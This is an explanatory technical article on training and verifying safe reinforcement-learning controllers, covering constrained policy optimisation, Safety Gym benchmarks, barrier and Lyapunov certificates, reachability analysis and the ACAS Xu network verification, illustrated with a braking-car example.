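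That limit can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times ε. If a run of the car ends at the first collision, its total cost can never exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.0007. If a new policy brakes slightly later and so raises the chance of a collision from a single state by 0.1 percentage points, ε is already above that threshold. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the method, has a bound with the same dependence on γ and notes that it loosens as γ approaches 1, unless the trust region shrinks to compensate.

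Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that guarantees the constraint holds exactly, but its steps would be too small to be practical. CPO uses the trust region instead. Its implementation also approximates the reward and cost as linear near the current weights and the divergence as quadratic, and it estimates all of these from a limited number of runs. The bound doesn't account for the errors that these approximations and estimates introduce.

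The algorithm then checks the proposed update against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary. If no update within the trust region appears to meet the limit, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost.

Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by penalizing the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which in their experiments almost completely offset the approximation errors. With this margin, CPO kept the cost close to the limit on simulated robots with up to 102 state variables. A Lagrangian method usually satisfied the constraint by the end, but its cost spiked during training. On the four-legged robot, the spike came at around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Two years later, however, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, were surprised to find that CPO did poorly compared with Lagrangian methods on a new set of tasks.

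### What the limit permits

Even if training works perfectly, it guarantees only that the expected cost of an episode is at most d, for episodes that begin and unfold as they did in training. A policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred meets a limit of 0.01 expected collisions per episode. A fleet of cars using this policy and making 10,000 approaches a day could have 100 crashes a day and still meet the specification.

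Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, think expected cost is the right measure for things like wear or energy use, where a small amount does little harm. They object to using it where any cost means a catastrophe, because no catastrophic failure is acceptable. Ruling out such failures seems to be the right goal. Two stricter criteria come closer to it, but both make learning harder.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the expected cost of the worst fraction of runs, such as the worst 1 per cent. If the car collides in one run out of 200, half of its worst 1 per cent of runs are collisions, so its CVaR is 0.5. The collision rate would have to fall to one in 10,000 to bring the CVaR down to 0.01. *TRC* (2023) builds CVaR into a trust-region method like CPO. Because only one run in a hundred enters directly into the average, an accurate estimate of CVaR takes far more runs.

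An almost-sure constraint requires the probability of any unsafe event to be zero. Wagner and colleagues show that this is equivalent to setting the cost limit d to 0, because costs are never negative. The Lagrangian method then works poorly, since the measured cost can't fall below the limit and so the multiplier can never decrease. The policy can behave unsafely if the multiplier starts too low, and it stays overcautious if the multiplier gets too high.

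CPO has a different problem when the cost limit is zero. Wagner and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which the policy can reach the reward only by passing through a state with one safe action and one unsafe action. While the policy still sometimes chooses the unsafe action, CPO reduces the cost by making the policy less likely to visit that state, and never recovers the lost reward. Similarly, a car that brakes badly would learn to stay away from the obstacle instead of learning to brake. Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward.

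### Results on benchmarks

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing these methods. It contains 18 simulated environments in which robots carry out tasks among hazards, with a new random layout in every episode. Ray and colleagues, who designed it, recommend reporting the final policy's reward and cost, as well as the average cost throughout training.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite, and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In many of these tasks, the robot incurs cost at each step it spends in a hazard, so a policy can enter hazards repeatedly and still count as safe.

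On tasks with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98 per cent and the reward by 45 per cent compared with unconstrained PPO. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms stayed within the cost limit on these tasks, but their results include exceptions, such as a Lagrangian method that had 2.38 times the permitted cost on a humanoid robot.

The 20 navigation tasks were harder. Ji and colleagues found that CPO's cost oscillated less than PPO-Lagrangian's during training, but by their figures CPO's final policy met the limit on only 8 of the 20 tasks, against 14 for PPO-Lagrangian. Some of PPO-Lagrangian's successes resemble the parked car. On one task, which requires a four-legged robot to reach a series of goals, it had zero cost but earned only 5 per cent of unconstrained PPO's reward.

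The largest recent comparison is by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*. They trained seven safe methods and plain PPO on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps each, with ten random seeds. They also used a limit of 25. The table shows on how many of the eight tasks each method's final policy met the limit, and how many times it had the highest reward among the policies that did.

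| Method | How it treats cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best safe reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| PPO with PID | Multiplier with PID terms | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

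The fixed penalty worked well on the easy tasks but mostly failed on the hard ones, which supports the argument for adjusting the penalty. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often but rarely had the highest reward. Ji and colleagues had found that the PID version improved safety, but here it met the limit less often than PPO-Lagrangian, so its advantage seems to depend on the tasks or the tuning.

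The reward rankings are also easily changed. Tomilin and colleagues changed one general PPO setting, unrelated to safety, on a task where the robot pushes a block. Three methods that had earned rewards between 25 and 34 then earned about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Compliance with the limit was less sensitive to such choices.

Learning from camera images was much harder. On five of the eight tasks, no method, including unconstrained PPO, learned a meaningful policy even at the easiest level. On the other three, the methods earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit.

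Wagner and colleagues tested a stricter standard by setting the limit on violations to zero. They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each for 20 million steps with five seeds. On a difficult task in which a simple robot has to get to goals among hazards, SB-TRPO completed 68 per cent of its episodes without a violation. CPO reached 86 per cent, but its reward was negative. PPO-Lagrangian reached 47 per cent, with slightly less reward than SB-TRPO when unsafe episodes count as zero.

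On two easier tasks with speed limits, SB-TRPO had violations in at most 2 per cent of episodes. On the harder task, it had violations in about a third of episodes, which is far from almost-sure safety, and no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to rare cost signals and noise in finite samples, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

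### How constrained training fails

Constrained training can still involve many collisions. In the Lagrangian example, the car collides in 5 per cent of runs for about 50 rounds before the multiplier is high enough, which at 100 runs per round means 250 collisions. OpenAI's stated aim for Safety Gym was something like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any, which constrained training alone does not achieve. Wagner and colleagues do not address safety during training and assume that training takes place in simulation or a controlled setting. This is reasonable, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

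Rare events are difficult to learn to avoid, even in simulation. Suppose the car collides in one run out of 10,000 and the limit is one in 100,000. About 99 per cent of batches of 100 runs contain no collision, and after each one the algorithm lowers the multiplier slightly. A collision raises it again, and the updates are correct on average, but the learner gets very few examples of what to avoid. If the simulator never produces the event, the measured rate is zero and the constraint has no effect.

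Testing the finished policy may not reveal the fault either. Tomilin and colleagues use 128 test episodes, and a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred has a 28 per cent chance of completing that many without a crash. This matters less for their benchmark, where costs are frequent, than for rare events such as collisions.

A cost function can also omit a hazard. If the car's cost counts only collisions with the obstacle ahead, a policy that brakes so abruptly that the vehicle behind hits the car has zero cost. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that people can train cost functions on human judgements, as they do with rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting a person should carry over from one task to another.

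The second point is a real advantage of keeping cost separate. The first is weaker, because human judgements can have the same gaps. Krasowski and colleagues note that safety constraints are hard to convey through human feedback when they are conditional or rarely come up, and many serious hazards are of this kind.

Finally, conditions may change after training. The policy that brakes at 42 metres meets the limit only because so few cars arrive at 25 m/s. On a faster road where one car in ten arrives at that speed, the same policy collides in 10 per cent of runs, ten times the limit. Speeds not seen in training could lead to even worse results, since the network's output there is largely untested. Krasowski and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning agents perform poorly in such unfamiliar states.

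### Where no model exists

The best argument for constrained training is that methods with stronger guarantees are often unavailable. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe learning can't be used without a model that covers the system's safety-relevant behaviour. For a humanoid robot with a hundred state variables walking over loose ground, no one may be able to write down such a model, let alone compute a safe set from it, but an engineer can still count the robot's falls and set a limit on them.

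Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for these methods in settings where unsafe actions do no major damage. A robot that learns in simulation and falls on a padded floor fits this description. So does a limit on battery use or motor wear, where the operator cares about the average. An engineer has little reason to rely on an average alone for the braking car, because its safe set is already known.

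## Training a controller together with a proof

An engineer who has a model of the system can reason about states that never came up in training, and so can ask for more than good average performance. Some training methods use the model to produce a proof that the controller is safe. They train a second network to serve as the proof, restrict the controller to a family that is safe by construction, or compute reachable sets during training and penalise any overlap with the unsafe set.

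### What a certificate has to satisfy

A barrier function h proves that a controller is safe without anyone having to compute its trajectories. For a closed loop that moves continuously according to ẋ = f(x), h must meet three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- ∇h(x) · f(x) > 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

The expression ∇h(x) · f(x) is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory would have to take h from zero to below zero, but h is always rising when it equals zero. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) uses the same conditions with the sign of the function reversed.

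For the braking car, the obvious candidate is the spare room, h = d − v²/10. Suppose every run starts at a gap of 100 metres and a speed of at most 25 m/s. Then h is at least 37.5 at the start, and it is negative whenever d is negative. Under full braking, the gap shrinks by v metres per second and the speed falls by 5 m/s every second, so

dh/dt = −v + (2v/10) · 5 = 0

The candidate narrowly fails the third condition, which requires a positive rate. The car is still safe, because h stays constant while it brakes and so can't drop below zero. But a trained network will not produce a rate of exactly zero at every state, and any error in the wrong direction would break the proof.

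A learned certificate therefore needs some margin. With h = d − v²/8, h increases at a rate of v/4 under full braking, which is positive as long as the car is moving. The engineer has to treat the state where the car rests against the obstacle separately. This certificate requires a gap of 50 metres at 20 m/s, although 40 would be enough.

The third condition depends on the controller as well as on h. The policy that holds its speed until the gap is down to 42 metres fails this condition. At 25 m/s and a gap of 62.5 metres it is not yet braking, so h = d − v²/10 is zero and falling by 25 metres per second. No other h would work for this policy, because it does crash at 25 m/s. The controller has to change, so it is trained together with the certificate.

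A Lyapunov function V proves stability instead. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, state its conditions for a target state x* and a region S that trajectories never leave:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in S.
- ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 at every other state in S.

V works like height in a bowl, falling along every trajectory until the system reaches the bottom. S then lies inside the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system converges to the target. Researchers usually take S to be the states with V(x) ≤ c, for the largest c they can prove. If S also doesn't overlap the unsafe set, V proves safety as well.

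### The counterexample-guided loop

Zhao and colleagues represent both the controller and the barrier function as networks and turn each condition into a penalty. For example, the penalty for the third condition is max(0, ε − ∇h(x) · f(x)), where ε is a small margin, computed at sampled states where h is close to zero. Training adjusts both networks until the penalties sum to zero.

In the paper's running example, a car drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight line. It starts within 1 unit of the line and must stay within 5, and its heading must stay within 90 degrees of the line's direction. The controller has one hidden layer of 5 neurons, and the barrier function has one of 10. The training data include a grid of 256 by 256 states. After training, an SMT solver, a type of constraint solver, checks the barrier conditions over the whole domain.

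If that check fails, the state that broke a condition is useful training data. This leads to a loop:

1. Train the controller and the certificate on sampled states until they meet the conditions there.
2. Have a verifier search the whole domain for a state that breaks a condition.
3. Add any such counterexample to the training data and go back to step 1. If the verifier proves that none exists, stop.

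For the car, the verifier could return the state at 62.5 metres and 25 m/s. Training would then push the policy to brake earlier at high speed.

The loop comes from software engineering, where it is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes its pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier as unintuitive but surprisingly effective on many problems.

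However, the loop is not guaranteed to end. Correcting the networks at one state can break a condition at another, and the networks may be too small to represent any valid certificate. There may also be no certificate to find. If an engineer includes 30 metres and 20 m/s among the car's starting states, no controller can prevent a collision, and the loop will keep producing counterexamples without showing that the task is impossible.

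Li and colleagues found that training fails without a good starting point, because counterexamples appear faster than training can remove them. Earlier methods therefore started from a carefully tuned conventional controller or one trained by reinforcement learning, which takes expert knowledge of each new system.

Their own method has a preliminary stage that produces a controller which already works from almost everywhere in the estimated region. It relies on a theorem by Zubov, under which a suitably scaled Lyapunov function marks the exact edge of the region of attraction. One such function is

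W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt)

where φ(t, x) is the state at time t of a run that starts at x, the target is the origin, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up how far the system is from the target throughout the run. If the system settles quickly, W is small. If it never settles, the integral is infinite and W is 1.

During training, the current estimate of W shows roughly which states lie inside the region and which lie near or beyond its edge, so the method can draw samples from both groups. In higher dimensions, random sampling rarely covers both. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training domain, so nearly all random samples would have fallen outside it.

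### How much of the state space a certificate covers

A valid certificate may cover only a small region. Li and colleagues report regions of attraction between 5 and 150,000 times larger by volume than those of earlier methods. In a system with six state variables, volume scales with the sixth power of width, so a region 150,000 times larger is only about seven times wider in each direction. Even so, the increase suggests that some earlier certificates covered very little of the region a controller could stabilize.

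A controller can also work over a larger region than its certificate covers. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a learned controller holds an iron ball at a set height, and the SMT solver dReal confirms the Lyapunov conditions. The Lyapunov function decreases over a larger set than the certified region, and the paper suggests that the true region of attraction is therefore larger too. This is plausible but not proved, because a trajectory could still leave the set where the function decreases.

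Some recent work makes certificates easier to check by building conditions into the network. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose output is positive away from the target whatever their weights, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. After training, it also expands the certified region step by step without retraining. The paper leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

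Verification has also become faster. Li and colleagues adapted α,β-CROWN, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, and report that it was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they could formally verify. They exclude a small region around the target, where the learned function is never exactly zero and some violations are unavoidable. So they prove only that the system gets close to the target and stays close, which is enough for most purposes.

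Checking a learned Lyapunov function is now also a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with a trained controller and Lyapunov function for a four-rotor drone (quadrotor) moving in a vertical plane. So that network verifiers can handle the problem, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them.

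### Restricting training to a safe family

Sun and Shoukry reverse the order by working out which controllers are safe before training one. Their method uses the fact that a network of the common ReLU type computes a rule of the form u = Kx + b within each flat-sided region of the state space. It has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells, and divide the possible values of K and b into families.
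2. For each pair of a cell and a family, compute an over-approximation of the states that the system could enter in one step.
3. Mark the obstacles as unsafe. Then mark every cell from which each family might lead to a marked cell, and repeat until no new cells turn up.
4. In each remaining cell, keep only the families that cannot lead to a marked cell.

In the car example, suppose a cell contains gaps of 44 to 46 metres and speeds of 19 to 20 m/s, and the car decides every half second. A family that holds the speed could reduce the gap to 34 metres at 20 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 40 metres, so step 3 has already marked the cell containing that state, and step 4 rules the family out.

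Coarse cells make the method discard safe states. For example, a cell with gaps of 38 to 42 metres and the same speeds includes the state at 38 metres and 20 m/s, from which the car can't stop in time. The method has to discard the whole cell, although the car could still stop from about seven-eighths of the states in it.

The method then trains a small network for each remaining cell, by imitation or reinforcement learning. It adjusts the weights of each network's last layer to bring the network into a safe family, a step called projection. The earlier layers determine the borders of the flat-sided regions, so changing the last layer does not move them. Within each region, K and b depend linearly on the last layer's weights, so finding a small change that brings every K and b into the family is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. A final network combines the small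 ones by switching on whichever belongs to the current cell.

Safety follows by induction, because any controller in a permitted family leads from any state in a remaining cell to another remaining cell, where the same is true. This argument does not depend on the training data or the reward, so even a badly trained network is safe on the model.

The same argument can't prove that the system reaches the goal, because the over-approximation contains states that the system might never enter. Ruling out a family of controllers because the over-approximation touches an obstacle is at worst overcautious, but if it touches the goal, that means only that some controller in the family might get there from some state in the cell. For example, a car that brakes fully in every cell satisfies the safety proof but stops far short of the obstacle.

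Sun and Shoukry therefore choose, for each cell, the safe family that can bring the largest share of the cell's states closer to the goal, and steer training towards it. If a small network fails verification, only that network needs retraining, so repairs take fairly little computation.

They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables, using 552 cells and 160 families. Computing the reachable sets and the links between cells took a little over two minutes. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data by imitation, the largest with three layers of 128 neurons. They found starting states from which all of these networks hit an obstacle but the projected controllers did not. A controller trained by this method also drove a small robotic car safely around a track for several laps.

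The main obstacle is the number of state variables. On a simple linear system, the number of cells doubled with each added variable, from 69 with two variables to 17,664 with ten, and the time to link the cells rose from 0.7 seconds to 2.7 hours. If the doubling continued, a humanoid robot with a hundred state variables would need more than 10³¹ cells. Sun and Shoukry call the time for ten variables reasonable, which is fair for a computation that engineers do once, but the time grows too quickly for the method to handle much larger systems.

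### Reachable sets in the training loss

Other methods avoid dividing up the whole state space by following only the states that the controller can reach from its starting states. The boxes that Chaudhury and colleagues penalise for overlapping an obstacle are one example. If a box spans positions from l to u and an obstacle spans positions from a to b, a suitable penalty is

max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

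which is zero if the two do not overlap. The bounds are differentiable, meaning that training can calculate how a small change in each weight would move them. It can therefore adjust the weights to move or shrink the boxes directly, without waiting for a simulated run to go wrong.

Chaudhury and colleagues also applied their method to a drone model with six state variables, and the boxes avoided both obstacles for all 20 steps. They also tested a simpler policy that avoided the obstacles in every sampled run. Its boxes overlapped one obstacle, so their fast verifier can't prove the policy safe, although it may well be.

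*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) combines such penalties with an ordinary reward. Training starts with a horizon of one step and gradually lengthens it. A change that makes step 30 safe can make step 12 unsafe, so the method records starting regions that came close to a violation and continues to train on them.

Long horizons take a lot of memory and time, so the method also splits them into stages and starts each stage from the box produced by the previous one. For lane following with a horizon of 20 steps, 20 rounds of training on one region took 25 seconds with this technique and 186 seconds without it.

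If a single controller can't cover all the starting states, the method trains extra controllers for the unverified regions and picks one at the start of each run. One controller was verifiably safe from 97.6 per cent of the starting regions in the two-dimensional quadrotor task with fixed obstacles, but from only 74.7 per cent in the three-dimensional one. With several controllers, both figures reached 100 per cent.

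The table compares the results with five other safe reinforcement learning methods, including PPO-Lagrangian. The verified horizon is the number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety from every starting state.

| Task | State variables | Verified horizon, Wu and colleagues | Verified horizon, best other method | Reward, Wu and colleagues | Reward, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
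| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles by car | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Flat quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Flat quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

In lane following, the verified controller earned little more than half the reward of the best alternative, which was already safe from over 99.9 per cent of sampled starting states. That is a lot of reward to lose for the last fraction of a per cent of safety, though in the other tasks the loss was small or absent. A controller can also be safe in nearly all samples and still be hard to verify. On the flat quadrotor with moving obstacles, PPO-Lagrangian was safe from 99.6 per cent of sampled starting states, yet the verifier could not prove that it would stay safe for 50 steps from any of its starting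 regions.

Each quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a 50-step horizon covers only one second and a 15-step horizon only 0.3 seconds. A proof over a fixed horizon has the same weakness as checking one action at a time, because the system may be in the losing set when the horizon ends. The car, for example, would be in the losing set if it started with a gap of 50 metres and held 20 m/s for one second.

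Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than one based on a set that the system never leaves, but argue that it is more practical. In their tests, the controllers stayed safe for entire runs of 500 steps, though safety for most of each run was checked by sampling rather than proved.

Chaudhury and colleagues show how to close this gap in a small case by penalizing boxes that keep moving or growing late in the run. For a simple vehicle, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that the vehicle stays in the step 22 box forever. That box is about 5.5 units long, while the goal region is only 1 unit across, so the proof guarantees that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside it.

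### Why the finished controller still needs a check

A penalty of zero on the sampled states does not prove that the certificate's conditions hold between them. Zhao and colleagues used a grid of about 65,000 points for two state variables. The same resolution for six variables would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ points, and a condition could still fail between two of them. Li and colleagues search for counterexamples during training by following gradients, because this takes little compute. This search can also miss violations, so finding none does not prove that the certificate is valid.

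Penalties based on reachable sets cover the states between samples, but training weighs them against other aims, such as reaching the goal. The total for Chaudhury and colleagues' drone was still 2,382 when training ended, and nobody can tell from this number whether a box touches an obstacle. Wu and colleagues say that their training procedure does not by itself guarantee safety over the full horizon, and they verify all the steps again afterwards.

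A loss can be designed so that a value of zero amounts to a proof. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses over-approximations to evaluate the barrier conditions on whole sets of states instead of single points. If the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold at every state in those sets, and no separate verifier is necessary. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on most benchmarks, particularly for systems with many state variables. However, it trains certificates for a given system, and training a controller at the same time is harder.

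Even there, a sound calculation on the final weights is necessary, and the loss provides it. In Sun and Shoukry's method, the last projection serves as that calculation for safety.

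## Verifying a controller after training

Testing is the easiest way to check a finished controller, but it gives a much weaker result than a proof.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the braking car completes 1,000 simulated approaches without a collision. If its true collision rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of this would be only 5 per cent, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. In general, n runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, so it takes about three million such runs to show that fewer than one run in a million fails.

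This bound applies only to approaches drawn the same way as the tested ones, and it doesn't show how the policy behaves in any particular rare state. Suppose one car in 10,000 arrives at 25 m/s and the rest arrive at 20 m/s. There is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 tests include no fast car. The engineer would then correctly report a collision rate below 0.3 per cent for the policy that holds its speed until the gap is down to 42 metres, even though that policy crashes whenever a car arrives at 25 m/s.

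A verifier avoids this problem because it covers every state in a region, however rarely each one occurs.

### Checking single decisions

The simplest property to verify concerns a single decision. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a set of forbidden actions, and the verifier determines whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification. In its example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The region contains every sensor reading that noise could produce in this situation, and the forbidden action is driving forward.

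Step-wise verification has the most mature tools because it needs no model of how the robot moves. But the result is only as useful as the property being checked. For example, an engineer could check whether the car always brakes fully when the gap is below 42 metres. The late-braking policy does, so the verifier would prove the property, but the car would still crash at 25 m/s. A better property is that the car brakes fully whenever the gap is below v²/10. The verifier would refute this with a counterexample, such as a gap of 50 metres at 25 m/s, but the engineer has to know the safe set to write that property down.

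### Exact search

A verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs. Each neuron in a ReLU network either passes on a positive input unchanged or outputs zero. Once one of these two cases is fixed for every neuron, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and a linear program can determine whether a forbidden output is possible. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

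Exact methods search through these combinations without listing them all. A mixed-integer solver represents each neuron's case with a 0-or-1 variable, while a satisfiability solver treats it as a logical either-or. Both fix neurons one at a time and abandon a branch when it leads to a contradiction. Because the problem is NP-complete, the search can still take exponentially long.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this search practical for networks of a few hundred neurons by putting off the choice of case. The algorithm starts with values that may break some of the ReLU rules and corrects these violations one at a time, using steps from the simplex method for linear programs. It splits on a neuron only after correcting it five times. It also tightens the bounds on each neuron's value, and after it had split on about 10 per cent of the neurons, these bounds often determined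 the case for the rest.

One comparison used eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per property, while none of the five general-purpose solvers solved more than three.

### Bounding the output

A faster approach computes bounds on the network's output instead of searching for a specific input. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

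ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Both terms are in their positive case throughout this range, so the output is (x + 1) − x, which is always 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute bounds, treats the two terms separately. The first lies between 1 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because they allow x to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other.

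Splitting the input range tightens the output bounds. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first term lies in [1, 1.5] and the second in [0, 0.5], so the output lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The upper half of the range gives the same bounds. Each further split halves the error again.

Verification can end in three ways, depending on what the engineer wants to prove:

- Proved: the bounds exclude every forbidden output. If the output must stay above 0.4, this happens after the first split.
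- Refuted: the verifier finds an input with a forbidden output. If the output must stay above 1.2, any x is a counterexample.
- Undecided: the bounds include both permitted and forbidden outputs, and the verifier has found no counterexample when it stops. If the output must stay above 0.4, this is the result without splitting.

A true property can remain undecided however long the verifier runs. Suppose a network computes (x + 1) − x and its output must be at least 1. On a piece of the input range with width w, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − w, which is below 1 for any w above zero. Better tools carry each bound through the network as a linear function of the input, so they can subtract x from x + 1 and get exactly 1 without splitting the range.

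When a neuron's input can be positive or negative, linear bounds are also loose, so modern verifiers combine them with splitting. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, adjusts them to be as tight as possible, and splits where they are still too loose. It can split either the input range or a neuron's positive and negative cases. Splitting the input range works well for controllers with few inputs, since halving each of five inputs gives only 32 pieces, whereas halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image would give more than 10⁹²⁴.

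Marzari and colleagues compared tools on policies trained by reinforcement learning for small simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They found that bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew, but they still recommend satisfiability solvers for debugging, where an engineer wants a concrete state in which the policy fails.

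### Following the closed loop

To verify the whole closed loop, the usual method pushes sets of states through the controller and a model of the dynamics:

1. Start with a set that contains every starting state.
2. Compute bounds on the controller's actions over this set.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the system could pass through before the next decision, and check that it does not overlap the unsafe set.
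4. Take the states possible at the moment of the next decision, and return to step 2.

Step 3 has to cover the time between decisions. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and decides every half second travels 10 metres between decisions, so it could fly through a wall without being inside the wall when it makes any of its decisions.

Over-approximation does more harm here than for a single decision, because the error from each step carries into the next. Suppose the car is on an open road and its controller aims for 10 m/s by choosing an acceleration of 10 − v every half second. The new speed is v + 0.5(10 − v), or 0.5v + 5. If the car starts between 9 and 11 m/s, its speed is between 9.5 and 10.5 after one step, and between 9.75 and 10.25 after two.

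A loose analysis treats the speed and the acceleration as independent. The speed is between 9 and 11 and the acceleration between −1 and 1, so the analysis computes a new speed between 8.5 and 11.5. After another step, the computed range is 7.75 to 12.25. This is nine times as wide as the true range, and it keeps growing while the true range shrinks. Eventually it will include so many speeds the car could never reach that the verifier will be unable to prove anything.

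A tight analysis can prove safety for all time from a single step. The range after one step, 9.5 to 10.5, lies inside the starting range of 9 to 11, so the car can never leave that range. The starting range is therefore a fixed point of the computation. The loose analysis never reaches a fixed point because each range it computes is wider than the last.

One way to limit the growth is to verify a simpler kind of controller. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into box-shaped cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. The verifier cuts each set along the cell borders, so each piece has a single, exactly known action and only the dynamics contribute error. Cutting produces many pieces, but the verifier can merge those that end up in the same cell.

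Because exact reachability is undecidable in general, a sound verifier that always stops must leave some safe systems undecided.

### Proofs without a time limit

Differential dynamic logic is a way to prove safety over an unlimited time without computing reachable sets. It is a formal language for statements about programs that control physical motion. For the car, the statement to prove is

d ≥ v²/10 → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0

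The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that what follows holds after every possible run. So if the car starts with enough room to stop, then after any number of rounds of control and motion it has not hit the obstacle.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) divides such a proof into two parts. The engineer first replaces the network with a rule that permits a range of actions. In the car, the rule would permit any acceleration that leaves enough room to stop at the next decision. A proof in differential dynamic logic shows that every controller obeying this rule is safe forever. A network verifier then checks that every individual decision the trained network can make obeys the rule.

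If the weights change, only the second part has to be repeated. The rule contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues break such conditions down into linear ones that existing tools can handle. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the standard format for specifications can now express nonlinear conditions, which should make such rules easier to check.

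*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies a theorem prover for this logic to a neural network that controls a car. The approach requires a suitable rule and an invariant that proves the rule safe, and finding them can be very hard for a machine with many moving parts.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-studied example of a verified controller is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The table's size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

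Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of single decisions on an early prototype. Some properties applied to most of the networks and others to only one, for a total of 171 checks. Of these, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. For example, they proved for 42 networks that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

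The proofs could take a long time. One property is that the networks give "clear of conflict" a good score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove this for 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

The counterexamples also needed interpretation. Katz and colleagues had expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and slow, but 35 networks broke this rule. The networks turned out to strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, and this behaviour was judged acceptable. Another counterexample, found after 11 hours, was a real discrepancy between a network and the table, and was to be corrected by retraining.

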